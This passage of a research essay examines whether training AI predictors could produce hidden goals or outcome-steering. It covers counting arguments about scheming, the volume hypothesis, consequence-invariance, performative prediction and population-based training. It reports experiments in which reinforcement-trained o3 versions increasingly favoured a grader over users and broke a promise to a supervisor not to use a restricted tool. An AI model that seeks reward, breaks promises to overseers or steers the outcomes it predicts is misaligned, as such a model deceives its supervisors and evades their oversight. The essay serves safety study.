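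Carlsmith defended the hazy version as a way of reasoning under ignorance. Suppose we know only that Bob ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems reasonable to think he probably had Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that he went golfing last week, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses. A similar guess about his leisure would have been wrong, but we still know little about his taste in food. Carlsmith agrees that real evidence about what training tends to produce could quickly outweigh the count.

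This seems right, and it also weakens Belrose and Pope's conclusion that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming leaves us ignorant of how likely scheming is, so they need positive evidence about training to justify such a low number. They offer only brief suggestions, such as that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change.

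A different reply shows what a better count would have to include. In a discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argued that counting goals and measuring their simplicity are equivalent. Suppose that the machinery for pursuing any goal takes c bits to specify, and that there are G possible goals. Picking out one of them takes another log₂ G bits. The total share of weight settings that pursue some goal is then

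G × 2^−(c + log₂ G) = 2^−c

The fraction of models that pursue goals depends on c, the number of bits needed to specify the goal-pursuing machinery, and not on the number of possible goals. A longer list of goals adds more models, but each goal then takes more bits to specify, so each of those models is rarer and the two effects cancel.

In the airport's rain model, if steering machinery takes 20 bits more than forecasting alone and does nothing for accuracy, about one weight setting in a million has it. If it takes 100 bits more, the share is about 10^−30. Nobody knows the real value of c, and neural networks are only roughly like random programs (the formula for simplicity bias gives an upper limit, so a simple function can still be improbable). But goals could become likely if some of the machinery also improves the forecasts, because the loss will then favour it and the extra bits will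 no longer count against it. Whether planning helps prediction in this way is a separate question.

The two counting arguments are compatible because they start from different assumptions. Bengio and colleagues consider all possible predictors and ask how many would cause harm. Carlsmith assumes a capable model that already pursues some goal and understands its own training, and asks what the goal is likely to be. Byrnes likewise argues that counting is evidence against a network being able to plan and deceive at all, but is irrelevant once we assume it can. Carlsmith's argument about schemers therefore gives little reason to expect goals in a rain model. A model with no information about its training could not work out that accurate forecasts would protect its goal, so it would have no reason to forecast well for that purpose.

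In an experiment from the same discussion, Langosco and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train a program to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to go right instead of going to the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training games fixed this. Astronomically many stranger goals would also have matched the original training games, but the program learned a simple one. Because the experiment used reinforcement learning, it does not show that a predictor would acquire a goal, but it fits the view that a goal's simplicity matters more than the number of possible alternatives.

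### Does training choose fairly?

Counting weight settings predicts what training finds only if training finds each function roughly in proportion to the number of settings that produce it. Some experiments suggest that it does. An earlier version of the Boolean paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), compares gradient descent with a procedure that draws random weights and discards every network that fails to fit the data. To a first approximation, the two methods find any given function with the same frequency.

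Chiang and colleagues (2022) tested this with a procedure called "Guess & Check", which draws random weights until a network happens to reach a low training loss. According to Scherlis and Belrose, these networks generalised much like networks trained by gradient descent, at least on the very simple tasks that Chiang and colleagues tried. Guess & Check doesn't use gradients, so this result suggests that, among networks that fit the training data, those that generalise are more common than those that don't. Chiang and colleagues call this the volume hypothesis, meaning that good solutions take up more of the space of possible weights.

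Networks that fit the training data but generalise badly do exist, and they can be close to ones that generalise well. In an experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for failing on held-out examples. The resulting "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on the training set but scored below 53% on a test where chance was 50%. Many of them had weights close to those of an ordinary trained network, which scored 98.5%, so ordinary training had passed near many bad solutions and still ended at a good one.

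This experiment comes closest of these to supporting Bengio's argument. The poisoned networks resemble dangerous predictors because they match the good networks on the training loss but differ elsewhere, and training found them only when someone added a reward for them. But the resemblance is limited, because fitting every training example while failing on nearly every new one probably takes a complicated function, whereas a harmful pattern of errors might be simple.

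Scherlis and Belrose measured volumes directly. Starting from a trained network, they estimated how much of the space around it they could cover before the network's behaviour changed noticeably. Networks that had overfitted occupied smaller regions, as the volume hypothesis predicts. In its strongest form, the hypothesis is that training draws weights θ with probability

P(θ) ∝ ρ(θ) · exp(−L(θ))

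where ρ is the initialisation distribution and L is the loss. Scherlis and Belrose think that this is probably false for real networks. They find it more reasonable that training divides its probability among separate low-loss regions according to their size, without necessarily being fair inside each region. They also suggest that Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, partly undoes the advantage of simple functions, which could explain why it often generalises worse. So the choice of training algorithm may change which of the well-fitting models turn up.

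### The no-enrichment assumption

Bengio and colleagues avoid the mistake in the overfitting argument, at least in their main theorem. R_shell is a probability under the initialisation distribution, so a function already counts for more if many weight settings produce it. Their loss also measures accuracy over the whole range of training queries, so a model that had only memorised some answers would be in a different loss band from one that had learned the pattern.

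The remaining assumption is the cap on enrichment, C_bad, which the paper calls the no-enrichment requirement. The theorem follows almost immediately from this assumption, so nearly all the difficulty is in justifying it.

Within a narrow loss band, L(θ) is almost constant, so the factor exp(−L(θ)) is nearly the same for every model and cancels. If the strongest form of the volume hypothesis were true, training would leave the dangerous fraction of each band unchanged, and C_bad would be about 1. The experiments showing that training roughly follows the initialisation distribution are therefore evidence that C_bad is moderate, at least for the properties they measured.

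They reveal very little about extremely rare properties, however. Mingard and colleagues ran gradient descent from 1,000 starting points for each target function. If a certain kind of function had a probability of 10^−300 under random sampling and 10^−9 under gradient descent, C_bad would be 10^291, and the two methods would still look identical in every experiment of this size. (A probability of 10^−9 might be low enough for most purposes, but it would not be the one that the geometry promised.)

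C_bad also can't be small for every property. Gradient descent moves downhill until little slope remains, so a gentle slope is much more common among trained networks than among random networks with the same loss. Consequence-invariant training, in which no update depends on what the predictions cause, doesn't prevent this. It only stops training from selecting models for their predictions' effects. Bengio and colleagues allow that training may favour some properties in this way, but expect any connection with danger to be accidental. For goals, that expectation assumes that the machinery for pursuing one is neither easier to learn nor more useful for prediction than the alternatives.

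#### How much accidental information would it take?

In the sphere example, with 10,000 queries of which 100 matter for the harm, the dangerous fraction is at most e^−722, or about 2^−1,040. Each bit of information about where the dangerous models are can double their share, so about 1,040 bits of accidental information would offset this rarity completely.

This is a lot to acquire by accident, but training supplies far more. Scherlis and Belrose's figure for Pythia 31M corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits of selection. Less than a millionth of that would be enough in this example, if it happened to point towards the dangerous set. The comparison is rough, since those bits describe one particular network in great detail and almost all of them presumably have nothing to do with harm. It still shows that training supplies ample signal, so the limit on C_bad has to come from that signal being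 irrelevant to harm.

Bengio and colleagues expect this information to grow only with m, the number of errors the harm requires. In the example, that isn't quite enough to preserve the rarity. With m = 100, the rarity disappears if training leaks about 10 bits for each query that matters, which is still growth in proportion to m. The argument becomes much stronger as the number of possible queries increases. If there are a million queries, but the same 100 matter and the threshold is still 10%, training would have to leak about 4,300 bits for each query that matters. The argument is therefore stronger for a system that answers questions about everything than for a narrow model, whose inputs may vary in only a few independent ways.

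#### Simplicity and flat directions

The sphere calculation also relies on counting functions. It spreads probability evenly over patterns of error, as a uniform choice does over Boolean functions, and a separate term, K_B^μ, corrects for the real starting weights. The Boolean experiments show how large an unfavourable correction might be. Even in the networks with the weaker simplicity bias, the simplest functions were 10^25 times as probable as under a uniform choice, which is 83 bits for 128 inputs, or 0.65 bits per input. By comparison, the rarity in the sphere example is only about 0.10 bits per query.

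We can't simply subtract these numbers, because the two settings are too different. A correction this large would also apply only if the dangerous patterns of error were among the simplest in their loss band. Still, a harmful pattern with a short description could be far more common than we would estimate from the geometry, even though it involves thousands of separate errors.

The volume hypothesis also adds to Bengio and colleagues' concern about harmful errors in flat directions, where changes barely affect the loss. Low-loss regions extend furthest in those directions, and training tends to end up in large regions.

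Narrow models have many flat directions wherever data are scarce. Suppose that unusual storms make up one day in 10,000 of the airport's records, and that the true chance of rain on such days is 50%. A model that forecasts 10% on those days incurs an extra loss of about 0.51 each time, which raises its average loss by only 0.00005. Training therefore does almost nothing to correct the error, so large errors about unusual storms may be common among well-trained models. Such errors would not amount to steering, since they need not adapt to anything. But we can infer little from a low average loss about what a model will do in rare conditions, where a harmful pattern would add least to that average.

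#### Testing the assumption

Bengio and colleagues suggest searching trained models for dangerous ones. They also suggest reaching low-loss bands without ordinary training, using methods from statistical physics or a noisy version of gradient descent that samples weights in proportion to their probability. In the appendix, they also propose a test for accidental information, which checks whether the gradients, curvature or other training features of models with matched losses predict which models belong to a stand-in for the dangerous set. If these features predict membership well, the information is available for training to act on.

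The poisoned networks suggest that an adversarial search can find bad models in a band even when ordinary training would practically never produce them. Finding a few would therefore prove little unless we also knew how frequent they were. A search among trained models also can't separate R_shell from C_bad, because a high frequency of dangerous models might come from either the starting distribution or training.

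For very small predictors, it should be possible to separate them. Researchers could produce one set of models by gradient descent and another with the same loss by Guess & Check, then measure the fraction of each set that changes its forecasts when the consequences of those forecasts change. The ratio of the two fractions is the enrichment. Mingard and colleagues drew 10^8 random networks to measure simplicity bias. With that many, the comparison would work only for properties that are reasonably common among the few networks that fit. It could show whether training favours steering at all, but it could not confirm a figure like 10^−314.

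Bengio and colleagues also offer a weaker result that does not depend on the no-enrichment assumption. Suppose the Predictor's answers converge to the ideal posterior as training uses more computing power, and the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place. Then the Predictor becomes safe in the limit, regardless of the path training takes or how rare dangerous models are. But real training always stops short of the limit, and the result does not bound the danger when it stops.

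## Does minimising prediction error on fixed data reward pursuing a goal?

Training would favour goal-directed models if pursuing a goal lowered the loss. Suppose the airport's rain model learns from a fixed archive, and nobody uses its forecasts during training. Its forecast for a day in 1987 can't change the weather in 1987, or which day the training procedure feeds in next. The total loss is the sum of the daily losses, and each forecast affects only its own day's loss, so a worse forecast for one day never lowers the loss on another.

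The writer porby, on the online forum LessWrong, expects ordinary prediction training to produce very little "instrumentality" in a model's outputs, meaning the tendency to take intermediate steps for the sake of a goal. porby reasons that a program learning a long game by reinforcement learning may have to make thousands of moves before it receives any reward, so almost everything it learns is a means to something later. A predictor receives a score for each output immediately, based on a known answer, which leaves hardly any room for such means.

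### The cost of a slanted forecast

If rain follows 70% of the days with a certain pattern and the model forecasts 50%, its average loss on those days exceeds the best possible by

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.2355 − 0.1532 = 0.082

in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Over 1,000 such days the model pays about 82 nats, and no later example repays it. A chess program might give up its queen because the sacrifice wins the game ten moves later, but the forecaster has no later moves to profit from.

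Training also pushes against the slant each time. Networks usually produce a probability q from an unrestricted number z, with q = 1/(1 + e^−z). The slope of the average loss with respect to z is q − p, where p is the true frequency. Here the slope is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so gradient descent raises the forecast, and the slope is zero only at 70%.

Small slants add much less loss, because the added loss grows roughly with the square of the error. Forecasting 69% instead of 70% adds 0.00024 nats per day, about 350 times less than forecasting 50%. If 1,500 days in the archive fit the pattern, the total is 0.35 nats, which is too little to distinguish the two forecasts reliably. The frequency of rain in a sample of that size would typically be off by about a percentage point anyway. Training therefore leaves small slants in place, though it doesn't favour slants in one direction over another.

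The model has limited capacity and makes all its forecasts with the same weights, so a change that improves the winter forecasts may worsen the summer ones. Training keeps the change if it lowers the total loss. The worse summer forecasts are a side effect and do nothing to improve the winter ones.

porby's other consideration is the sheer number of scores. A single reward at the end of a game is compatible with many ways of playing and many goals. A large language model gets a score on trillions of words and word fragments, and any goal that sometimes called for a false prediction would raise the loss wherever that happened. porby accepts that these constraints stop where the training data stop. A model could in principle predict superbly on everything that resembles its training data and pursue something else elsewhere.

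porby thinks several unlikely things would have to happen together for training to produce a predictive model that pursues a hidden, unwanted goal. The goal-pursuing machinery would have to predict better than simpler alternatives and work towards something beyond a single output. It would also have to keep its unwanted goal while already being capable enough to hide it, and add so little complexity that gradient descent could find it. porby knew of no pure predictor that behaved this way, but called for experiments because there was so little data on the question. The argument is stronger on what the loss rewards than on what training might produce as a side effect.

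### Reshuffling the future

Bengio and colleagues formalise the condition that training must not reward a model for the consequences of its answers. Stated informally, nothing in the objective, the update rule or the choice of which saved version to keep may favour a model because of what its answers cause. For example, if the airport ran three versions live for a year and kept the one with the lowest error, that choice could depend on what the forecasts had caused. Training may still include questions about consequences, such as how many flights an airline will cancel after a storm warning, as long as it penalises wrong answers and not unwelcome events.

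The formal version rests on a simple idea: if training has no preference among futures, swapping their labels should make no difference. Consider all the ways the world could go. A reshuffle σ matches each possible world one-to-one with another, under two conditions. It must leave the past alone, including the training data and everything that caused them, and it must preserve the prior, which is the set of probabilities assigned before seeing any data. The reshuffle also translates statements. If σ swaps the two results of a coin toss tomorrow, for example, it translates "heads" as "tails". Write σQ for the predictor that results from translating every question before putting it to Q:

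(σQ)(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

Consequence-invariance then has three versions, each of which must hold for every reshuffle σ.

- A predictor is consequence-invariant if σQ = Q. It has to give heads and tails the same probability.
- An objective J is consequence-invariant if J(σQ) = J(Q). It has to give the same score to a forecast of 60% heads and a forecast of 60% tails.
- A training process is consequence-invariant if P(σQ_t | σQ_(t−1)) = P(Q_t | Q_(t−1)), where Q_t is the predictor after step t. A move from 60% heads to 55% heads has to be as likely as a move from 60% tails to 55% tails.

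The ideal posterior meets the first condition. If D stands for the data and P_0 for the prior, then

P(σy | σx, D) = P_0(σy, σx, D) / P_0(σx, D) = P_0(y, x, D) / P_0(x, D) = P(y | x, D)

because σ leaves D unchanged and preserves the prior. An objective that rewards effects fails the second condition. Suppose that it prefers one of two equally accurate predictors because using that predictor makes heads more likely. Swapping heads and tails should reverse the preference, but an invariant objective has to give the same scores as before.

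Bengio and colleagues require the objective and the training process to be invariant, but not every predictor during training, since a network with random weights will almost certainly make lopsided errors. An invariant training process does not favour any one of several mirror-image goals, but it could still produce a model that pursues one of them. If the distribution of starting weights is also symmetric, a model that favours heads is exactly as likely as one that favours tails. With K mirror-image goals, of which a model can pursue only one, each has a probability of at most 1/K, but the probability that the model pursues one of them could still be 1.

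So the condition makes any particular goal unlikely if it has many mirror images, but it doesn't limit the chance that the model ends up with some goal or other. The safety theorem therefore also assumes that goal-directed models are rare at the start. Bengio and colleagues call invariance a strong requirement that is difficult to test from outside, and they leave exactly how it relates to the informal version for future work.

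### A random walk and a target at zero

An example from the same paper shows how an invariant predictor can still steer. A whole number z goes up or down by 1 at each step, and the predictor forecasts the chance that it will go up. The real chance then becomes whatever the predictor forecast, within limits of 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over another. A predictor could push z towards a target by forecasting 75% whenever z is below the target and 25% whenever it is above it.

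The relevant reshuffle is a mirror that swaps up with down and z with −z. It preserves the prior because the random numbers that drive the walk are uniform, and because the example assumes a uniform prior over the possible forecasts. An invariant predictor must satisfy

Q(up | z) = Q(down | −z) = 1 − Q(up | −z)

This means that the forecasts of an upward step at z and −z must add up to 100%, so the forecast at zero must be 50%. Equivalently, if b(z) = Q(up | z) − 1/2 is the predictor's bias at z, then b(−z) = −b(z) and b(0) = 0. The table gives these forecasts under three steering rules.

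| Position z | Towards 5 | Towards 0 | Towards 5 from above zero, −5 from below |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| −3 | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 0 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| 7 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Invariant? | No | Yes | Yes |

Steering towards 5 fails because the forecasts at −3 and 3 add up to 150% instead of 100%. Bengio and colleagues point out that steering towards zero passes because reflection leaves zero unchanged. In the long run, this steering keeps z within one step of zero 78% of the time, whereas an undirected walk of 10,000 steps typically ends about 80 steps from where it started. The predictor brings z back towards zero from wherever it is, which is goal-directed behaviour by the ordinary definition. The last column also passes, because reflection swaps 5 and −5, which are both five steps from zero.

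In a second version of the example, z moves around a ring, and a random offset at the start makes every position equally likely. Rotating the ring is then a valid reshuffle, so an invariant predictor must have the same bias everywhere and can't drive z towards any particular position. This protection depends on how many alternatives the reshuffles connect and whether the predictor's query language can express them. Bengio and colleagues call this dependence a critical caveat but do not analyse it.

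The caveat matters a great deal for a narrow model. The rain model has only two outcomes, rain and no rain, and swapping them would preserve the prior only if they were equally likely whatever the past weather. The symmetry condition therefore rules out almost nothing for this model. The model is protected for a simpler reason, which is that training on an archive of past weather does not reward predictions for their effects.

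### Ties between equally accurate models

Suppose one version of the rain model always outputs its estimated chance of rain, while another outputs the same estimate but adds 20 percentage points whenever the pressure falls below the lowest value in the archive. Their forecasts are identical for every training day, so they have the same loss, and the data provide no basis for preferring either.

Bengio and colleagues rule out such ties at the perfect minimum by requiring an objective that only the posterior minimises, across every question in the query family. The rain model's archive doesn't provide such an objective because it has no answers for conditions that never occurred. Training also stops before reaching the minimum, at a loss that many models share, and influences such as simplicity bias then determine which of these models training produces.

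Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing between predictions that are equally consistent with the world without regard to their consequences, for instance by picking the one that specifies the least about the future. This works when engineers can compare the candidate predictions, but it does not help them choose between two networks whose differences appear only in untested conditions.

A model whose goal is to have a low loss would also have the same loss on the archive as a model that simply predicts the weather, because both would give the same forecasts. But the goal would require extra computation without lowering the loss, and the weather data contain nothing from which the model could learn that it has a loss.

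### Preparing for later words

Fixed data do reward one kind of investment. Most language models are transformers, networks that read text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token at every position. At each position, the network computes internal values that later positions can read. Errors at later positions can therefore change what the network computes earlier. If θ_i stands for the weights as the network uses them at position i, and ℓ_j for the loss at position j, the gradient is

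∇L = Σ_i Σ_(j≥i) ∇_(θ_i) ℓ_j

The terms with j = i improve the prediction at position i. Those with j > i reward computation at position i that helps later predictions, even if it uses capacity that could have improved the prediction at i.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) considers two explanations for why a model's internal values often contain information about tokens further ahead. In "pre-caching", the network computes information that doesn't help the current prediction but will help later ones. With "breadcrumbs", the information that helps the current prediction also happens to help later ones. To distinguish between these explanations, Wu and colleagues used myopic training, which removes the terms with j > i, so that errors on later tokens don't train the computation at earlier positions.

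The first experiment used an artificial task in which early calculations can help with later predictions. At each position, the network receives a random number x. The target is usually x itself, but occasionally it is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Calculating ten sines at once is hard for a small network, so it helps to calculate each one when its number arrives. A network trained in the ordinary way learned to do this even when the sum was the target only 1% of the time and about 90% of the stored sines were never needed. Its scaled error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero.

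The effect was much smaller on real text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so myopic training kept 94% of the reduction in loss that the ordinary model got from context. They also trained a network that read the ordinary model's stored values but could devote all its computation to the current token. Its loss was 3.26, which suggests that preparing for later tokens raises the ordinary model's loss on the current token by only about 0.02 nats. In larger Pythia models, up to 2.8 billion weights, the benefit of pre-caching grew with model size.

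*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 under myopic training and 2.53 under ordinary training. The difference in data may explain some of this. The method was also stricter. Wu and colleagues had let later errors adjust the weights that put earlier values into a readable form, and this study did not. The models hardly needed pre-caching for simple grammar, but they did depend on it for a token's position in the original story, which relates to the story's larger structure.

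Rofin and colleagues also studied a narrow predictor, a transformer trained on randomly generated games of the board game Othello. It learned to represent even squares that didn't affect which moves were legal next. It learned this partly from errors on later moves and partly because the same weights serve every position, so a calculation that is useful at one position also appears at others. Errors on the immediate next move made no measurable contribution. Training can therefore produce calculations at positions where they have no immediate use, which qualifies porby's point that every step must serve the objective. However, these calculations still improved predictions somewhere in the game.

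If current and later predictions compete for the same internal values, separating them should lower the loss. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the network an extra step after each token, so that one step stores information for later and the other makes the prediction. The loss fell at every size tested, by 0.042 at 53 million weights and 0.068 at 1.7 billion. A control that had the extra step but did both jobs in it achieved most of the gain, and separation accounted for the remaining 0.02. That is about the size of the sacrifice in GPT-2, although the two experiments measure different things.

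How far ahead a model prepares seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that on artificial grammars, the computation before an output mainly concerned the next few tokens, whereas on path-finding problems it held a good deal of information about later steps. However, a model can hold information about later tokens without deliberately preparing for them. Rofin and colleagues found that in Gemma 2, an open language model from Google, the internal features most useful for predicting tokens further ahead tended to be those that mattered for the immediate prediction, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation.

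None of this rewards a model for steering what comes later. During training, the next input is the real next token, whatever the model predicted, so preparation can improve a later prediction but can't change the later tokens. The benefit of preparation also ends with the sequence. A model that reads whole chess games has dozens of later predictions to prepare for, but the rain model makes only one forecast per example, so it has none.

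Engineers can create a stronger link between outputs. Suppose a weather model forecasts six hours ahead, uses that forecast to predict the weather at twelve hours, and is trained to minimise the total loss on both forecasts. Distorting the six-hour forecast might then lower the total loss by making the twelve-hour forecast more accurate, in which case the model would sacrifice accuracy in one output to improve a later one. But the twelve-hour target would still come from the archive, so the distortion could lower the total loss only by bringing the later forecast closer to the weather that actually occurred.

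### Training on outcomes

Reinforcement learning removes this restriction when a model's actions affect what it encounters next and how much reward it receives. This dependence matters more than whether the method is called reinforcement learning. As porby notes, one could train a predictor by reinforcement learning with a reward that mimics the prediction loss. For the rain model, each forecast would be a complete episode, and the reward would be the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual weather. Training would be slower but should produce much the same model.

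Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied how outcome-based training affected o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. They took versions from different stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run without safety training. They examined how much each version's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader, the automatic process that scores its work.

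They trained two copies of each version on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader preferred one style of computer code and that users or OpenAI's leadership preferred another. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. If f is one of the styles, the measure is

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the alternative

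A model that ignored both parties would score zero, and one that sided with users would score below zero. The average gap in the grader's favour rose over the run. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap between them changed comparatively little.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then could not finish the task without it. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if they had described one that rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

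The trend was stronger on some tests than on others, and the measure doesn't show whether a model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. The study also compares different stages of reinforcement learning, so it can't show what further prediction training would have done to the same model. But it is direct evidence that training on outcomes can strengthen a goal-like tendency that nobody asked for.

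Højmark and colleagues expect more of this as training grows, because working out what the grader rewards is a strategy that scores well in many different tasks. *Physics of RL* explores the same idea in a toy mathematical model, where more diverse tasks make reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough diversity lets it dominate even if it was very improbable at the start. A narrow predictor, by contrast, has a single task. If that task is forecasting rain, working out what will score well is the same as working out whether it will rain.

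## What changes when predictions affect what they predict?

Suppose a newspaper publishes a model's forecast of the chance that a bank will suffer a run, in which so many customers withdraw their money at once that the bank can't pay. If the forecast is 50% or more, frightened readers empty their accounts and a run becomes 99% likely. If it is lower, most readers stay calm and the chance is 20%. Forecasts of 99% and 20% would therefore both be correct once printed. A forecast of 70% would be wrong, because printing it would raise the chance to 99%.

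This is performative prediction, in which announcing the forecast changes the outcome. If f(p) is the chance of a run after a forecast of p, an accurate forecast has to satisfy f(p) = p, and such a forecast is a fixed point. Its expected log loss is

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which comes to 0.056 nats for the 99% forecast and 0.500 for the 20% forecast. Both are accurate, but a nearly certain event is easier to predict. If engineers tried several forecasters on banks like this one and kept whichever had the lowest loss, they would keep one that causes runs. A model that learns from a fixed archive can't lower its loss this way.

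### Accurate forecasts and high-scoring forecasts

Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probabilities. The proof assumes that the forecast does not influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper and notes that most later work also relies on it.

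Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied what happens without the assumption. In their version of the bank run, readers react more gradually:

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. A forecast of 90% has an expected log loss of 0.325. A forecast of 97% makes a run about 94% likely, so it is wrong by three percentage points, but its expected loss is only 0.252. The error adds less to the loss than the more certain outcome removes.

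Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some situations, even when there is only one fixed point. If people's reactions vary smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. Chan had already found in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) that such rules fail to deter manipulation in a simpler model with two outcomes.

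The errors can be large even when the forecaster has little influence. Suppose raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the real chance by two. Under the quadratic scoring rule, which penalises squared error, the best-scoring forecast can then be wrong by as much as ten percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random situations with five possible outcomes, and found that the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the real probabilities was 0.10.

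With two outcomes, some scoring rules bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as one likes. But these rules make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on them might forecast badly where accuracy matters less. They still favour either the highest or the lowest fixed point. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for a given amount of influence.

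Some situations have no fixed point. If a forecast of 50% or more leads people to take precautions that cut the chance of an outbreak to 20%, while a lower forecast leaves it at 80%, any forecast is wrong once it is public. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* discusses a Covid forecast with this problem. It proposes conditional forecasts, for example one probability for each way people might respond.

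### Which kinds of feedback reward steering

A model can learn from outcomes that it influenced without being rewarded for influencing them. The difference shows up in the slope of the expected log loss L as the forecast changes:

dL/dp = (p − f(p)) / (p(1 − p)) − f′(p) · ln(p/(1 − p))

The first term measures inaccuracy and is zero at a fixed point. The second measures what the forecaster gains by moving the outcome, where f′(p) is how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast. Ordinary gradient descent treats the recorded outcome as fixed, so it follows only the first term. In the gradual bank run, the second term is −1.4 at the 90% fixed point. A process that included this term would push the forecast above 90%, while gradient descent on recorded outcomes would leave it at 90%.

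Retraining is the most common source of feedback. Engineers deploy a model, collect new data that its predictions have influenced, train the next model on those data, and repeat. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a model performatively stable if retraining on the data it has influenced returns the same model. They call it performatively optimal if no other model, once deployed, would have a lower loss on the resulting data.

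One of their examples is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. Starting from a forecast of 50%, retraining gives 70%, then 74%, then 74.8%, and converges to 75%, where the forecast equals the chance of heads. The performatively optimal forecast, which has the lowest expected squared error once its influence on the coin is included, is about 83%. The chance of heads is then only about 77%, but the expected squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the accurate forecast. If the chance of heads is 50% plus μ when the forecast is 50%, and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence, retraining converges to μ/(1 − ε) above 50% and the optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε) above 50%.

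Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl) and the data change little enough when the model changes. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Neural networks don't have bowl-shaped losses, but *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, reports that retraining has reached stable points with them too.

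In online learning, the model updates after each new outcome instead of in large batches. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of these methods also converges to stability, namely all those whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, judged on the same data.

Stable models need not be especially accurate. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the methods that find stable points converge to the model with the highest loss on its own data. This suggests that retraining doesn't reward models for making the world more predictable. Where there are several fixed points, the starting point determines which one retraining reaches. In the gradual bank run, a first forecast below 60% leads to 10% and one above 60% leads to 90%, regardless of which outcome is easier to predict.

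Retraining can still give a model the information it would need to steer outcomes. If the logs record both forecasts and outcomes, a later model can learn from them how readers respond to a warning, although the updates do not reward it for exploiting this.

Choosing between models by their results in use is different because the losses that engineers compare already include each model's effects. Both terms of the slope then count, which creates the pressure to steer that Bengio and colleagues warn of. Consequence-invariance forbids choosing models this way.

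The selection pressure depends on how often engineers choose between versions. Picking the best of three supplies at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of selection. This could favour a steering model that already existed, but it is far too little to build complicated machinery. An automatic procedure that makes such choices thousands of times can supply much more selection.

### An outer loop that changes what a model learns

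In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether population-based training, which engineers use to tune training automatically, would also select models that change their own data. In this procedure, many copies of a model learn in parallel. At regular intervals, the procedure replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate.

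Their first test was a small prediction problem. At each step, the model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so predicting zero for each minimizes the expected squared error at that step. But if the model's prediction for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the first number's variance from the expected error at the next step. If that variance is greater than 0.25, the higher prediction lowers the total expected error.

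Models trained by gradient descent alone passed the test, predicting close to zero. When population-based training was added, they often failed, making worse predictions that made later ones easier, even though the loss function was the same and each copy still learned by gradient descent. Failures were more common with large populations and short intervals, because a larger population is more likely to contain an unusual copy that benefits from its own earlier predictions, and the procedure then multiplies that copy.

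In the second test, a reinforcement learning agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating on the current move but reduces the next move's reward by one point. The agent's learning rule counts only the current reward, so it should defect. The agent defected under ordinary training but often cooperated under population-based training.

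Longer time horizons can't fully explain this, because cooperation also appeared when the procedure compared agents after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the procedure also responded to a correlation between cooperating now and receiving a higher reward, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time. They found the same effect in Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, without an outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time. Those runs used specially chosen starting conditions, and without them the agent always learned to defect.

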